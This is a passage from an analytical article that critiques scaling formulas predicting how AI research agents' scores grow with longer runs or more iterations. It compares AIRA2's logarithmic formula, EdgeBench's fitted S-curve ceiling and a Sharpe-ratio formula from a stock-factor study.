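The formula also wrongly predicts which of the two backbones gains more after hour 3. With the fitted values, it predicts a gain of 24.5 points for Gemini 3.1 and 18.4 for Gemini 3.0, but the actual gains were 11.4 and 16.1. A lower γ in the equation delays the gains, yet Hambardzumyan and colleagues interpret Gemini 3.1's lower γ as a sign that it improves quickly and then plateaus.

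Small differences in the parameters also lead to very different long-range forecasts. Eight workers would need 11 days to reach the 90th percentile with the Gemini 3.1 values, but 26 years with the Gemini 3.0 values. Even 11 days looks optimistic, since the five tasks on which AIRA2 is stuck limit its average percentile to about 87.

### Fitting the ceiling instead of assuming it

AIRA2's limit of 100 is one of the conditions that Hambardzumyan and colleagues imposed, so the data had no chance to show a lower one. *EdgeBench* estimates the ceiling from the data. Its S-shaped curve, introduced earlier, can be rewritten as

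S = S_max · h / (h + 1), where h = (t / t_mid)^k

Here t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and k is the steepness. The outer fraction is the same as in AIRA2's formula, but S_max replaces 100, and h is a power of time, whereas g uses the logarithm of time. Late in a run, each doubling of time shrinks the distance to EdgeBench's ceiling by a roughly constant proportion. In AIRA2's formula, each doubling closes a smaller proportion of the distance than the last, which is why reaching 90 can take 26 years.

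The ByteDance team fitted the curve to each model's average over 134 tasks, with a mean R² of 0.998. The curve also fit longer runs well, with R² of at least 0.993 over 28 hours (80 tasks and four models) and 72 hours (18 tasks and two models). In a stricter test, the team fitted the curve to only the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour runs and predicted the rest. The typical error was below one point for all five models. The forecast is useful, but it covers less than one doubling of time.

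The evidence for this particular equation is weaker than an R² of 0.998 suggests. A straight line in log time, the worst of the five forms the team compared, still has an R² of about 0.97 on Claude Opus 4.8's six published averages. The three other S-shaped curves had typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the chosen one. The team acknowledges that it can't choose between these curves on fit alone and prefers its equation for theoretical reasons.

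The theory treats a task as a network of small parts, each worth some of the score. Solving one part makes related parts easier, as a working baseline makes later debugging possible. If x is the share of the reachable score that the agent has already earned, progress depends both on what it has solved and on what remains:

dx / d(log t) = k x(1 − x)

Progress per doubling of time is therefore slow at first, fastest at the halfway point and slow again near the ceiling, and solving the equation gives the S-curve. The theory uses the logarithm of time because it assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching required.

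The average over many tasks follows the same curve only if the tasks reach their halfway points at similar times and progress at similar speeds. AIRA2's tasks don't, since some were finished within three hours and others barely progressed in 72. The average can still look smooth, but its parameters then partly describe the mix of tasks in the benchmark.

### What a fitted ceiling means

Three points are enough to determine an S-curve. The curves through EdgeBench's published average scores at 2, 4 and 8 hours level off at about 54 for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 66 for GLM-5.1. They predict 12-hour scores of 51.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 37.5 for GLM-5.1, almost exactly the observed 51.3 and 37.4.

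Yet the curves predict a higher ceiling for GLM-5.1, the weaker model. It trailed by at least 13 points throughout, but its gains per doubling had not started to shrink, so its curve keeps rising long after the run ends. If both curves were right, GLM-5.1 would catch up after about 12 days. But its predicted ceiling is probably higher only because 12 hours of data are too little to estimate where it would level off.

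The same calculation with AIRA2's eight-worker averages at 3, 24 and 72 hours gives ceilings of about 85 with Gemini 3.0 and 84 with Gemini 3.1. For both backbones, the S-curve comes within half a point of the 12-hour average, closer than AIRA2's own formula. This comparison gives the S-curve an advantage, because it is constructed to pass through the other three averages. Still, AIRA2's results are compatible with a ceiling well below 100.

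The fits don't establish a ceiling. If the 72-hour score with Gemini 3.0 were 1.4 points higher, about one standard error of the variation between runs, the fitted ceiling would rise from 85 to 106, which is impossible for a percentile. Longer runs would narrow the range of plausible ceilings much more than a better equation would.

### Counting iterations and adding the backbone

*From Search to Research* (Deng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured search in rounds of work instead of hours. On 50 tasks from the Chinese stock market, agents developed "factors", which are rules for ranking shares by expected return. In each round, the agent revised its factor and tested it on data up to June 2024. The researchers scored the saved versions on the following two years. They ran nine backbone models five times each for ten rounds, without telling the agents when the run would end.

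Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return relative to how much returns fluctuate. For the eight backbones with a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of model capability, they fitted

Q = 26.383 + 0.430 C − 25.588 b^(−0.020)

Q is the Sharpe ratio, b is the number of rounds, and C is the backbone's index score in standard deviations above the average of the eight backbones. An average backbone gets a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 after three rounds and 1.95 after ten.

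As b grows, the last term vanishes and the Sharpe ratio of an average backbone approaches 26.4. This ceiling has no practical meaning, because the best average in the experiment was 2.66 and, by the formula, reaching even 5 would take about 8,000 rounds. The exponent is only 0.020, so the curve is almost a straight line when plotted against log b, rising by about 0.34 per doubling. Deng and colleagues found that a logarithmic formula with no ceiling fitted equally well. Their measurements at 3, 6 and 10 rounds span less than two doublings, which is too short a range to show a plateau like the one in EdgeBench's curve.

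The formula puts the backbone and the length of the search on one scale. A backbone one standard deviation better adds 0.43, about as much as running 2.4 times as many rounds. When the researchers left out each backbone in turn and predicted its results from the other seven, the typical error was 0.193. The average gain from three rounds to ten was about 0.60, so the error is almost a third of the benefit a user would want to predict.

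One reason is that the formula predicts the same gain from extra rounds for every backbone. The index ranked the eight backbones perfectly by their Sharpe ratio after three rounds, but its rank correlation with their later gains was only 0.48. DeepSeek-V3.1's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.17 to 1.05 between rounds six and ten. The formula also implies that one backbone can never overtake another, but Bespoke Labs found that the fitted curves of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 crossed after about three hours.

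The return on more rounds also depends on how the agent uses them. Deng and colleagues compared one ten-round search with five separate two-round searches, choosing among the five by their results on the earlier data. The separate searches scored 5.0 to 6.4 points higher with all three backbones tested, on an overall score that also covers how faithfully the factor follows the assigned idea. In EdgeBench, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.8 did better in one continuous run. A team using any of these formulas therefore needs to fit it to runs organised in the same way as the one it is planning.

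Fitted curves may also go out of date quickly. On 18 EdgeBench tasks where models made similar first attempts, the ByteDance team measured how much each model improved in two hours. The gain was about eight times as large for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as for GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, and among the leading models it doubled roughly every three months. This growth can't continue for long because scores are capped at 100, but a curve fitted to last year's backbone may badly understate what a new one achieves in the same time.
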